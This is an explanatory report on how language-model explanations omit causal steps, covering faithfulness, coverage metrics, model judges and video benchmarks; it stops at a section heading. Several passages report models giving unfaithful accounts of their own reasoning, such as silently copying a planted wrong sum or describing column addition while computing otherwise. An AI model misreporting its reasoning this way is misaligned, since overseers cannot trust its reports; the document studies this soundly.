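# Missing steps in explanations written by language models: causes, measurement and remedies

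## What an explanation written by a language model is, and when it is faithful

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models, and they usually give a fluent explanation when asked why a bridge collapsed or why they rated a loan application as risky. People may read the first explanation to learn about the bridge, and the second to learn enough about the model to decide whether to rely on its rating.

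An explanation can fail either reader by stating something false or by leaving something out. Omissions are harder to catch because every sentence in the explanation may be true. The missing piece may be a link in the chain of events, such as the bolt that sheared before the bridge fell, or a factor that produced the model's own answer, such as the applicant's postcode. Researchers need different tools to detect these two kinds of omission, and a method that repairs one may have no effect on the other.

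### How a model writes

A model handles text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and generates even a long essay one token at a time. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (Patel, 2025) uses the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" as an example. Given the first four words, a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens computes 32,000 probabilities, one for each possible next token. If the model is well trained, "jumps" has the highest probability. The software adds "jumps" to the text and feeds the longer text back into the model, which then produces "over", and the process repeats until "dog".

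Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write this loop as

$$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus M(S_k)$$

where $S_k$ is the text after $k$ rounds, $M$ is the model and $\oplus$ means appending. Only the text carries information from one round to the next. The model's internal calculations last for a single round, and the next round has to rebuild whatever it needs from the words on the page. Levy and colleagues compare this to a person solving a problem on a whiteboard whose memory resets every ten seconds, and who may add one word per interval. Such a person might do several sums in the head and write down just the result. The board then holds what is needed to carry on, which is less than a record of the work.

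Models acquire this ability in stages. In pre-training, developers run a model through an enormous body of text and adjust it to predict each next token. Next comes supervised fine-tuning, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes as further training on specific datasets to improve performance in a particular domain. Patel points out that the model is still learning to predict the next token, but from a much smaller and better set of examples. To train a model to answer questions, developers give it questions with good answers attached, and they can attach explanations, such as ones people wrote, if they want the model to produce those too. However, a person's explanation of a fire does not show how a model would reach its own verdict on the fire.

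### Before the answer or after it

A rationale is a free-text explanation that a model writes for its answer, and it matters whether the model writes it before or after the answer. Reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer is called chain of thought (CoT). *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a right triangle whose shorter sides measure 5 cm and 12 cm. A model asked to find the perimeter step by step works out the third side, 13 cm, then adds the three sides to get 30 cm. Since each new token depends on all the text so far, the written "13" is available as an input when the model computes the "30". Developers now build on this with "reasoning systems", which use extra computing power for intermediate steps before they answer.

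A post-hoc explanation is written after the answer is fixed. If the model writes "30 cm" straight away and the user then asks why, the "13" in the reply cannot have helped to produce the "30". The model may have computed a 13 internally before answering, or it may have recalled the answer to a familiar exercise.

Only text that comes before an answer can influence it, but a chain of thought that comes first may still not explain the answer. Barez and colleagues imagine adding a false line to the triangle prompt, "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm". A model may then go through the same steps as before and copy the 32 at the end without mentioning the added line.

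Written steps can record little of a computation even when the computation depends on them. Levy and colleagues give the example of the Catalan numbers, a sequence in which a program computes each number from all the earlier ones. A program that has written 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 needs those numbers to compute the next one, 42. But a reader who sees just the list can only guess the rule, and another program could compute two numbers in each round and write down only the second.

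### Convincing and faithful

The standard terms for this gap come from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), which distinguished two qualities that researchers had often conflated. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process behind the model's output. One of the paper's examples is a system that makes a decision while an added component, trained on example explanations, writes an explanation for it. That explanation will tend to be plausible because the component has learned to imitate what people write, but Jacovi and Goldberg note that nothing guarantees it is faithful.

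In a present-day chatbot, the same model produces both the answer and the explanation, but this does not make the explanation faithful. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model generates its explanation by the same process as its prediction, without access to any information about that process. A model can therefore give a convincing but unfaithful explanation without any intent to deceive. For example, the most likely continuation of "The loan is risky because" is something a loan officer would write, and it stays likely regardless of what led to the model's answer.

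Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about settings such as a court, where a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the program's reasoning. In such settings, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome. They argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspecting an explanation, since anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation.

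An explanation can help people make better decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that supposedly highlights the words behind each output, but actually highlights random content words when the output is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the better-looking explanations more and do better at their task, even though the highlighted words had nothing to do with any decision. Faithfulness is also separate from correctness, since a model can give a wrong answer with a faithful account of the reasoning that led to it, as Herrewijnen and colleagues observe.

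Jacovi and Goldberg treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because an explanation approximates a process and so loses information by definition. They suggest that researchers ask whether an explanation is faithful enough to be useful in practice. Barez and colleagues do not require a chain of thought to put every internal computation into words, but they do require it to disclose all the critical causes of the answer and describe correctly how those causes relate.

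*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) measures faithfulness for a single factor, a piece of text inserted into the prompt. Influence is 1 if the insertion changes the model's decision and 0 if it does not. Mention is 1 if the explanation cites the insertion and 0 if it does not. The explanation is faithful when the two values match, so it fails if it cites an insertion that had no influence or omits one that did. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) applies a similar idea to the whole prompt. It defines a chain of thought as complete when it captures all the information in the prompt that bears on the answer. If the chain is incomplete, a shortcut remains, which is a route from the prompt to the answer that bypasses the written steps.

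These definitions make completeness part of faithfulness. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue instead, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, that an explanation can be incomplete without being unfaithful.

### The factory and the two standards

Consider an accident with five steps.

- E1: A budget cut postpones a valve repair.
- E2: The valve sticks.
- E3: Pressure builds in the tank.
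- E4: The tank leaks.
- E5: The staff evacuate the factory.

A manager gives a model the incident file and asks what led to the evacuation. The model writes: "A budget cut left the plant badly maintained, so the tank leaked and the factory was evacuated." The sentence is true and includes the beginning and end of the chain, but it has only the words "badly maintained" in place of the valve and the pressure (E2 and E3). How much credit those words deserve depends on the scoring rule.

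*Coverage of the story* is the share of the events' causal steps that the explanation states. Checking it requires the maintenance log, the pressure readings and perhaps the valve itself, but no knowledge of the model. *Coverage of the model's reasoning* is the share of the steps and factors behind the model's answer that the explanation states. The maintenance log can't show this, so a researcher has to experiment on the model, for instance by deleting mentions of the valve from the file to see whether the answer changes, or examine the model's internal activity.

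An explanation can fully justify an answer without accurately describing how the model reached it. Barez and colleagues recount an experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by Anthropic, added 36 and 59. Some of the model's internal features worked like a lookup table for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, while others calculated the sum. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in school, which is to add the digits column by column and carry the one. That explanation fully shows why 36 and 59 make 95, but it omits the part of the model's computation that resembled a table lookup.

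Conversely, an explanation can be faithful but uninformative. Suppose training has left a model with a strong association between budget cuts and industrial accidents, and the model answers the factory manager from this association alone. Deleting the valve and the pressure readings from the file does not change its answer. If the model writes "Plants that cut their budgets tend to have accidents, and this plant cut its budget", the explanation correctly states what produced the answer but gives the manager almost no information about the accident.

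Two different computations could have produced the original sentence about the badly maintained plant. The model may have used the valve and pressure steps and left them out of the text, in which case the sentence is an incomplete account of both the factory and the model. Or the model may have gone straight from the budget to the leak, in which case the sentence is an incomplete account of the factory but a fairly accurate account of the model. Adding E2 and E3 would fix the account of the factory in both cases, but in the second it would make the explanation less faithful to the model, because the text would include steps the model never used.

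### When an omission is a fault

No explanation states everything. The philosopher David Lewis holds in *Causal Explanation* (1986) that to explain an event is to provide some information about its causal history, which is far too large for anyone to tell in full. His example is a car crash involving an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver and a blind corner. The corner and an oncoming car caused a swerve, the swerve helped cause a skid, and the skid led the driver to brake. Lewis remarks that this covers only a few stages of the last second. The history also includes the birth of the driver's grandmother. Someone who blames the tyre and someone who blames the drink agree about what the history contains but disagree about which part is salient for the inquiry.

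Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications, mostly from philosophy and psychology, and found that people explain an event by picking one or two causes and rarely, if ever, expect a complete set. They also tend to ask why one thing happened rather than another, and the contrast decides which causes are relevant. For example, the postponed repair is a good answer to why the tank leaked this year rather than last year. But an explanation of why this tank leaked rather than the one beside it, which went through the same budget cut, has to mention the valve.

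*Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) likewise accepts that an incomplete set of causes can give a particular recipient useful information for a particular purpose. Adding steps can also make an explanation worse, since Lewis's list of ways to explain badly includes giving people more than they can handle as well as giving them too little.

Whether an omission is a fault therefore depends on the explanation's purpose. A practical test is whether a reader without the missing step would fail to predict, check or correct the outcome. The one-sentence explanation may well pass for a newspaper reader who wants to know whose decision lay behind the accident. It fails for an engineer at a sister plant that has had no budget cut but has a sticking valve. The explanation gives her no reason to expect a leak or to check the account against the pressure readings. If her plant did leak, she might conclude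 that more money for maintenance was the remedy, and the valve would stay stuck.

*Explainable AI* (2017) reports that people can typically fill in their own causal understanding from the one or two causes an explainer states. This works when the missing link is the obvious one, but otherwise readers may fill in the wrong link. "Badly maintained" fits a rusted tank wall at least as well as a stuck valve, so a reader who assumes rust will patch the wall even if the valve is at fault.

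The difficulty comes partly from the kind of link the model skipped. Miller reproduces a classification of causal chains that distinguishes events that only enable the next event from events that cause it. For example, installing a light switch enables somebody to press it, while pressing it causes current to flow to the lamp. The postponed repair only enabled the valve to stick. Many plants postpone repairs without an accident, so a reader who has E1 but not E2 or E3 cannot tell when a postponed repair is dangerous.

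The same test applies to how much of the model's reasoning an explanation covers. As Zaman and Srivastava put it, an explanation has enough detail when an outside observer could reproduce the model's prediction from it. Researchers disagree about how much is lost when an explanation falls short. Barez and colleagues discuss a model that reaches a correct diagnosis by copying it from similar cases in its training data, then explains it from textbook medicine. Some researchers value that explanation because it helps a doctor understand and verify the diagnosis. Barez and colleagues reply that it may create too much trust and hide systematic errors. Herrewijnen and colleagues go further and hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation.

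The defenders have a point about the current patient, since the doctor can compare the textbook account with the symptoms and test results. But the next patient may resemble the old cases and have a different disease. A doctor who believes that the model reasons from the textbook then has no warning that it will copy the old diagnosis again. Engineers face a similar difficulty when they repair a system. Barez and colleagues describe a self-driving car whose vision system detects a cyclist but classifies it as a static sign, while the chain of thought reports no obstacles ahead. Engineers who rely on that text will look for the reason the car failed to detect the cyclist, when the fault was in the classification.

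## Measuring whether an explanation contains every causal step

The oldest quick method for scoring thousands of explanations is to compare each one with a reference, an explanation that a person wrote for the same event. This method rewards resemblance to the reference, but a text can closely resemble a complete explanation and still lack one of its steps.

### Scores based on resemblance

*ROUGE* (Lin, 2004) describes a family of measures that count the words, word sequences and word pairs that a computer's summary shares with summaries written by people. The simplest, ROUGE-1 recall, is the share of words in the human-written reference that also appear in the text being tested. For the factory accident, the reference could be "A budget cut postponed a valve repair, the valve stuck, pressure built in the tank, the tank leaked and the staff evacuated the factory."

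The reference has 24 words. A copy that leaves out "the valve stuck" keeps 21 of them and scores 88%. Another explanation covers all five events in different words: "Managers delayed fixing a valve to save money. It jammed, pressure rose until the tank sprang a leak, and everyone left the plant." It shares only eight words with the reference, half of them "a" and "the", so it scores 33%.

The measure in *BERTScore* (2019) is kinder to paraphrase. A language model called BERT turns each token into a list of numbers, an embedding, which reflects the token's meaning in its context. The recall version of the score is

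$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\max_i s_{ij}$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens in the reference and $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between token $i$ of the explanation and token $j$ of the reference. Each reference token finds its closest partner in the explanation, and the score is the average of those similarities. "Jammed" can now stand in for "stuck".

But the same lenient matching also raises the score of the copy with the missing step. The second "valve" in the reference can pair with the "valve" in "valve repair", and "stuck" will pair with the word most similar to it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the three missing words have matches with similarities of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.6, and the other 21 match perfectly. The score is then 23.45 divided by 24, or 98%.

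Both measures, in their basic form, give every word the same weight, so omitting a causal step of three words may barely change the score. In *Curious Case of Language Generation Evaluation Metrics* (2020), removing the article "a" from a set of image captions cut their score on BLEU, another overlap measure, by 53.8% and their BERTScore by 12.9%, although a caption loses far more meaning without the word "people". *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics* (2021) found that most metrics failed to detect when names were missing from texts that were supposed to report a set of data in full. In *Revisiting Metric Reliability for Fine-grained Evaluation of Machine Translation and Summarization* (2025), ROUGE agreed less well with human ratings of coverage after researchers cut key sentences from summaries in Indian languages. None of these texts were causal explanations,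 but the measures calculate scores the same way for any text.

### Counting events and links

A more direct approach is to write down the causal chain and check the explanation against it. *Event recall* is the share of the chain's events that the explanation includes. *Link recall* is the share of the links between neighbouring events that it includes. A link counts only if the explanation mentions both events and presents the first as leading to the second.

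The model's sentence about the factory was "A budget cut left the plant badly maintained, so the tank leaked and the factory was evacuated." Its scores depend heavily on what one counts:

| Measure | Items in the chain | Items the sentence states | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event recall | E1 to E5 | E1, E4, E5 | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| Recall of intermediate events | E2, E3, E4 | E4 | 1 of 3 (33%) |
| Link recall | E1→E2, E2→E3, E3→E4, E4→E5 | E4→E5 | 1 of 4 (25%) |

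Even this marking is lenient, since it accepts the budget cut as E1 although the sentence never mentions the postponed repair.

Event recall overstates how complete the sentence is, because the ends of a chain are easy to state. The model got E5 from the manager's question, which asked what led to the evacuation. Link recall is stricter. The claim that the budget led to the leak is true, but it skips three links and gets no credit for any of them. Leaving out a single middle event also removes two links, so an explanation that omitted only the pressure would score 4 of 5 on events and 2 of 4 on links. A bare list of the five events would have perfect event recall and a link recall of zero, because it states no connections between them.

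A judge has to decide whether a sentence states a particular causal link or, if the method instead uses questions about the events, whether the explanation answers them. People are slow and expensive, so researchers often use a second language model as the judge.

Using a model as the judge may bring back the problem with resemblance. *CLEAR-3K* (Liu, Baraniuk and Sonkar, 2026) tested 21 models on whether one statement explained another, using 3,008 pairs of statements. The models often accepted a pair because the two statements were about the same things. The best models scored 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Larger models tended to accept too many explanations, while smaller ones rejected too many.

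### Language models as judges of completeness

Mittal and Arike (2026), in *C²-Faith*, tested whether judges notice missing steps. They used PRM800K, a public collection of model-written solutions to competition mathematics problems, in which people have labelled each step as correct and useful, neutral, or wrong. Mittal and Arike kept 450 solutions in which every step was labelled correct and useful. They made four shortened versions of each, 1,800 in all, by randomly deleting 10, 30, 50 or 70% of the steps in the middle. The median solution had 13 steps, of which eight counted as the middle. For a solution of that length, the 10% cut removes one step and the 70% cut removes six, nearly half of the full solution.

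The judges were OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, and DeepSeek-V3.1. Each judge read the problem and the shortened solution and gave a coverage score from 0 to 4. A 4 means that all the reasoning is present, a 3 that most of it is, and a 2 that several important steps are missing. In the instructions' example, about a right triangle with shorter sides of 3 and 4, a solution that just says "I must compute sqrt(25) = 5" earns a 2 because it skips the steps that lead to the 25.

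For comparison, Mittal and Arike had GPT-4.1 produce reference scores under the same instructions, this time with the original solution and a list of the deleted steps. The mean scores were as follows:

| Middle steps deleted | Reference | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.47 | 3.82 | 3.90 | 3.75 |
| 30% | 3.06 | 3.74 | 3.86 | 3.63 |
| 50% | 2.44 | 3.39 | 3.67 | 3.26 |
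| 70% | 2.17 | 2.95 | 3.29 | 2.91 |

With 70% of the middle steps deleted, the judges' average scores were still around 3, the score for a solution with most of its steps. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave a 3 or a 4 to three quarters of these solutions, and the other two judges did so for more than half. The judges also couldn't reliably tell which solutions the deletions had damaged most. The correlation between a judge's scores and the reference scores (1 means the same ranking, 0 no relation) never exceeded 0.33 at any level of deletion, and it was practically zero for DeepSeek-V3.1 at the mildest level.

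The same judges were much better at detecting illogical steps. Mittal and Arike replaced one middle step in each solution with a plausible but wrong version, for example by changing "add 19x" to "subtract 19x", and asked the judges whether the step followed from the ones before it. GPT-4.1 caught 83% of the wrong steps, o4-mini 92% and DeepSeek-V3.1 95%. DeepSeek-V3.1's higher rate was partly due to a greater tendency to reject any step, since it also rejected 30% of the original, correct steps, compared with 10 to 11% for the other two.

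Some of the gap between detecting illogical steps and detecting missing ones comes from how the questions were posed, because the judges knew which step to examine when they checked for illogical ones. When they had to search a whole solution for the bad step, they picked the right one in only 56 to 68% of cases, and they reported errors in 40 to 55% of the flawless solutions.

The benchmark has two weaknesses. First, it deletes steps at random, regardless of what a reader needs. PRM800K gives its top label to any step that is correct and moves the solution forward, which can include a line of routine algebra that any competent reader could do without. If a solution has lost only such lines, a score of 4 may be right. Second, the benchmark has no coverage scores for the intact solutions, so it cannot show how far a judge's score falls when the first step is deleted.

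The reference scores are a bigger worry because they come from GPT-4.1, which is also one of the judges, and no person checked them. Mittal and Arike respond that o4-mini's averages are closer to the reference than GPT-4.1's own at every level. This is evidence against a simple bias in GPT-4.1's favour, but it doesn't show that 2.17 is the correct average for the most severe cuts. A model that has just read a list of deleted steps might give a solution a lower score even if those steps didn't matter.

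GPT-4.1 scored the same solutions under the same rubric in both roles, with and without the list of deleted steps. At 70% deletion, its average score was 0.78 points lower with the list. Its completeness scores therefore depended considerably on whether it was given the list, and this result holds even if the reference scores are wrong. All the judges' averages fell as more steps were deleted, so they detected the deletions to some extent. But a score of 3 from one of these judges is weak evidence of whether an explanation has most of its steps.

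The test also covers only the written solution. The instructions are to judge whether the text contains all the reasoning "the model needed", but nobody examined the model that wrote it. In this report's terms, the benchmark is closer to measuring coverage of the story than coverage of the model's reasoning, with the full solution standing in for the story's events.

Studies with firmer answer keys found the same pattern. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) took complete notes of medical consultations, made a copy of each with one fault, and had a judge score both. Counting ties as half, the eight judge designs ranked the faulty copy lower 79 to 94% of the time when the fault was an added or altered fact, and 50 to 63% of the time when it was an omission. Guessing would give 50%. The lead author works at Composo, a company that uses such judges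 in its own evaluations. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) found a larger gap when models reviewed draft answer keys and could remove or add entries. The models caught 71 to 86% of the planted wrong entries and restored 10 to 15% of the deleted ones.

In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) suggest that omissions are so much harder to detect because of attention, the mechanism that lets a model draw on earlier parts of a text. Attention works on tokens, and a gap has none. In their experiments, the models had both the original document and the cut version, and only had to list the missing lines. Three models that found inserted lines almost perfectly in poems, and with scores of at least 86% in computer code, did 56.9% worse on average at finding missing lines. Putting a marker in each gap raised scores by 35.7% on average, which supports the explanation. However, markers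 would not help a judge, because anyone who could place them would already know what was missing.

The models in *AbsenceBench* and C²-Faith date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better. Extra reasoning helps somewhat. Fox and colleagues reran one of their prompts, which told the judge to list the facts before checking them, and this time let it reason at length. The share of omission pairs it ranked correctly rose from 55% to 67%.

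### Human readers

People do not seem to find omissions much harder to catch than factual errors. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted faults. The physicians caught omissions and factual errors at about the same rate, but only a quarter to a third of each.

In *Explanatory Completeness*, the psychologists Korman and Khemlani (2017) studied how people judge completeness in simpler material. They gave participants chains of causes, some with a break, and had them choose questions to ask about the links. Participants detected the breaks in all three experiments. Any chain of causes can be traced further back, and many participants also wanted to know what had caused the first event.

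*How people detect incomplete explanations* (2018), by the same researchers, then asked 51 people to imagine they were teachers marking students' explanations of imaginary things, such as a factory device called a Zindo. One explanation was that releasing a valve causes the Zindo to engage a pump, and that engaging a pump causes it to narrow an aperture. On a scale from 1 (definitely incomplete) to 5 (definitely complete), two-link explanations like this one averaged 3.56. One-link explanations, which went straight from the first event to the last, averaged 2.71.

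That difference is the study's closest measure of the effect of a missing middle step, but it is hard to interpret. Korman and Khemlani theorize that an explanation feels complete when the reader can fit it into a single mental model of what happened. The theory correctly predicted lower ratings for explanations that listed two separate causes of one effect, or two separate effects of one cause. It did not predict a low rating for the one-link chain, which also fits into a single model. The one-link explanations were shorter, and people may simply have wanted more. Korman and Khemlani left these explanations out of their second experiment.

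In later experiments, which Khemlani summarises in *New theory on explanatory completeness*, people preferred connected chains to descriptions with a gap, such as "A causes X and B causes C". Readers can see that gap because nothing joins X to B. The sentence about the factory leaves out two events but has no visible gap, because "so" joins the bad maintenance directly to the leaking tank.

Participants also knew nothing about Zindos, so they had no background knowledge to fill gaps with. People fill gaps readily in familiar settings. *How does it end?* (Şimşek, Aydın and Huff, 2024) describes research on viewers who miss part of a film. If the story is coherent, viewers tend to fill in the missing moment, and when they see the scene later they may think they have seen it before. A reader who knows something about factories may fill a gap in the explanation of the tank in the same way, and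 never notice that it skipped the valve.

All these experiments test whether readers notice gaps in a story. Readers have even more trouble working out how a model used its own text. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) examined chains of thought that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 had written for primary-school arithmetic problems. The researchers removed one earlier sentence at a time and had the model rewrite the next sentence. If the meaning of that next sentence changed, the removed sentence had influenced it. Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 questions, picking the one influential sentence out of four in each.

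Participants were right 29% of the time, and guessing would have given 25%. No participant answered half or more of the questions correctly. On the 25 questions where at least half the participants agreed on an answer, that answer was correct only 40% of the time. Neither experience with AI nor taking longer helped. Participants' accuracy differed by model, at 38% for DeepSeek-R1 and 21% for Qwen-3.

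In one problem, about a man who runs 60-metre sprints, the task is to choose the earlier sentence that explains why the model wrote "Each sprint is 60 meters". The correct choice is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", because without it the model went on to something else. The sentence that restates the problem, including the 60 metres, would seem the more natural choice.

The example also shows the limits of the test. The original question gave the length of the sprint, so the model could get it from there after losing the sentence that repeated it. The remark about breaking the problem down may have determined what the model wrote next without affecting the final answer. The participants were wrong about what would happen if a sentence was removed, though they may have been right about where the information came from. Their error matters to anyone who wants to judge whether a chain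 of thought includes the steps that led to the answer just by reading it.

In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) tested whether the layout of a solution helps people evaluate it. They showed 50 participants solutions by OpenAI's GPT-5 in six formats. These included an ordinary chain of thought; Plan-and-Solve, which states a plan and then carries it out; and Least-to-Most, which splits the problem into subproblems and solves them in order. Some solutions contained one planted error, and participants had to say where it was or report that there was none.

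| Format | Preferred it overall | False alarms on correct solutions | Found the planted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Plan-and-Solve | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Least-to-Most | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |

Plan-and-Solve was the most popular format, and participants most often named Least-to-Most as the best for locating errors. Yet these two produced the most false alarms of the six. The percentages are based on small numbers, though, because each participant judged only one problem in each format. No format had more than 50 judgements, and the difference in false alarms may be between two people and five.

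More importantly for completeness, Lim and colleagues planted only wrong calculations and wrong premises. Participants could choose "missing reasoning step" as an error type, but it was never the right answer. The study is therefore a reason not to trust people's preferences about formats, but it is still unknown whether a plan or a list of subproblems makes a missing step easier to see.

### What a sound coverage score needs

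Neither model judges nor human readers reliably notice missing steps, so a sound score has to start from an annotated chain, which is a list of the events and links prepared in advance. The list should come from the record of the events, not from an explanation that looks good. Fox and colleagues checked 98 clinicians' notes, of the kind that other researchers use as references, against transcripts of the consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, and more than half of the discrepancies in the larger of the two collections were missing facts.

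The score should then give credit for each link separately. A judge can answer "Does the text say that the stuck valve made the pressure build?" by checking the text, whereas "Is anything missing?" doesn't tell it what to look for. Fox and colleagues found that switching to specific checks helped more than any rewording of the general question. The best of their ordinary scoring judges flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the complete ones. A system that first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked them one at a time flagged 24.6% of the notes with an omission and 2.7% of the complete ones. When the same procedure was put in a single long prompt, with room to reason, the figures were 36.9% and 6.2%. Most omissions still went undetected, but these judges had to list the facts themselves. If people have already annotated the causal chain, the judge only has to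 check each link.

Finally, the score needs a rule for steps that any reader would supply, because annotators can always divide a chain more finely. Suppose one of them inserts "an alarm sounds" between the leak and the evacuation. The chain now has five links, the factory sentence states none of them, and its link recall drops from 25% to zero, even though readers would have assumed the alarm. Fox and colleagues ran into this problem on a larger scale when one of their judges checked each note against about 62 facts from the consultation, with no filter for importance, and flagged 98.7% of the complete notes as incomplete.

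Importance is hard to judge consistently without written criteria. When two models graded the importance of the same medical details using their own judgment, their agreement was 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With a written rubric, two graders reached 0.66, although the graders and the details differed between the two comparisons.

For causal chains, the rule could be based on a trial. An evaluator would remove a step, show the explanation to several people from its intended audience, and ask them what happened in between. If nearly all of them supply the right step, it can come off the list. For example, most people would probably guess that somebody raised the alarm before the staff left. But some would say that the tank had rusted if asked what happened between the budget cut and the leak, so the valve has to stay on the list.

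## What models leave out when they explain multi-stage stories

A few groups have worked out the chains of steps behind film clips, formal proofs and short narratives, and used them to test language models. The studies of film clips give the clearest measurements of missing steps. Their researchers also fine-tuned some models to write causal chains, whereas the text models below were only prompted.

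### Questions that only the middle of a story can answer

Ghermi, Kalogeiton and Laptev (2026), in *From Cause to Effect*, gave models a film clip, a start event and an end event, and asked for the events that connect the two. For one clip, the model has to explain how taking a selfie led to a hiking stick hitting a groundhog. Most of the models were video-language models, which take film frames and text as input.

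The reference chains started as audio descriptions, the narration that tells blind viewers what is happening on screen. Ghermi and colleagues wrote descriptions for 20 silent short films and reused existing ones for clips from other films. A language model turned the descriptions into a graph of which event caused which, and the researchers reviewed the graph and extracted chains from it. The silent films yielded 205 chains with an average of 7.7 events, and the film clips in the test set yielded 1,031 with an average of 6.2.

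Each generated chain gets two scores. The first, from 0 to 100, measures similarity by pairing the generated events with the reference events in order and comparing the embeddings of each pair. Like BERTScore, it accepts paraphrases.

The second score, Causal-QA, is the percentage of multiple-choice questions that a small language model, the reader, answers correctly when it sees only the generated chain. For the factory accident, a question might be "What made the pressure build in the tank?" The sentence about the badly maintained plant would earn some credit for similarity but would not help the reader answer this question.

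Ghermi and colleagues kept a question only if the reader answered it correctly from the full reference chain but failed both with no chain and with just the start and end events. Two people given the reference chains correctly answered 94.2% of a sample of 150 questions. One of the five options is always "Cannot be determined from the chain", so a reader with an uninformative chain can choose it and score well below the 20% expected from random guessing.

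These are some of the results on the film clips, before any fine-tuning for the task:

| Model | Similarity | Causal-QA |
|---|---|---|
| Text model, start and end events only | 45.6 | 7.5 |
| Text model, with subtitles but no pictures | 52.9 | 20.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 54.6 | 21.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, version that reasons first | 40.3 | 24.9 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 47.9 | 29.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 61.6 | 26.4 |

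The model in the first row had no access to the clip or its dialogue, so it had to make up the middle of the story. Its similarity score was still more than four fifths that of Qwen3.5-9B, which had both. GPT-5.4-mini's chains scored only about two points higher on similarity than these guesses, but they let the reader answer almost four times as many questions. Even the best of these chains left the reader unable to answer 70% of the questions.

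The similarity score is still somewhat useful. When annotators compared pairs of generated chains with the reference and picked the better one, the score matched their choice 79% of the time, against 72% for a version of ROUGE. It is less reliable when a chain has a single fault. Replacing one event at random did not lower the score in 13% of trials, and swapping two events did not lower it in 28%.

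### Lost steps, invented steps and unseen steps

Every model was given the exact number of events to write, so a missing step shows up as a vague or invented event rather than a shorter chain. In one film, a rescue worker's skis hit a helicopter's propellers and the helicopter falls from a mountain. GPT-4.1-mini wrote that the helicopter takes off and approaches the mountain, which leaves the crash unexplained. In another, a driver looking for cigarettes nearly hits a car, brakes hard and vomits. The model wrote that he lights a cigarette just before a tyre bursts.

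In the helicopter example, the model may have left out the collision with the skis because the collision is brief and the model didn't detect it. Giving Qwen3.5-9B 256 frames of the film clips instead of 32 raised its Causal-QA score by 6.1 points, so some of the steps it left out were absent from its input. Similarity stopped improving at about 128 frames.

Causal-QA also tests details other than causal links. Some wrong options name the wrong person or tool, so a chain that states the right link can still lose a point for leaving out the tool. Since Ghermi and colleagues did not ask people to write chains, nobody knows how a careful human explanation would score. The results are therefore better evidence about which models convey more of the intermediate steps than about how many of those steps any model leaves out.

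*CaST-Bench* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) measures separately how well models find the steps and how well they draw a conclusion from them. It has 2,066 questions about everyday videos that last 14 seconds on average. One question is why a child on a balance bike has stopped moving, and the answer involves an adult who has crouched down to deal with the child's shoe. A model has to list its evidence, with the time and position of each piece in the video, before it chooses an answer. The best of the 15 prompted models tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered 50.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 91.9% for people.

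They then gave some of the models the correct chain of evidence, after removing any statements that revealed the answer:

| Model | Answers directly | Writes its own chain first | Receives the correct chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.0% | 50.3% | 75.6% |
| GPT-5 | 43.9% | 46.3% | 71.9% |

Models did slightly better when they wrote out a chain of steps and much better when they were given the correct one. They could often draw the right conclusion from the steps but could not find the steps on their own. Finding the steps was not the only difficulty, since Gemini 2.5 Pro still got a quarter of the questions wrong when given the correct chain.

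Zhang and colleagues also had models answer in their own words, and used a Gemini model as a judge to grade the results. The judge was instructed to grade logical consistency from the model's answer and reasoning alone, and it graded coverage by comparing the reasoning with the reference chain. Every model scored highest on consistency, and coverage was the weakest of the four qualities graded. The size of the gap means little, because the judge had different instructions for the two grades. But a person who reads an explanation without having watched the video also has only the answer and reasoning to go on, and so would be judging the quality on which models scored highest.

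Many correct answers came with the wrong evidence. GPT-5 gave a correct answer with well-placed evidence for 12.7% of the questions, a figure Zhang and colleagues call the "faithful answer rate". For another 32.9%, its answer was correct but none of its evidence was in the right place. The faithful answer rate compares the explanation with the video, so it does not directly measure the computation that produced the answer. It may also be too low, because a model has to write coordinates for every second of evidence and may notice the right thing but fail to locate it.

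### Text models with every step in front of them

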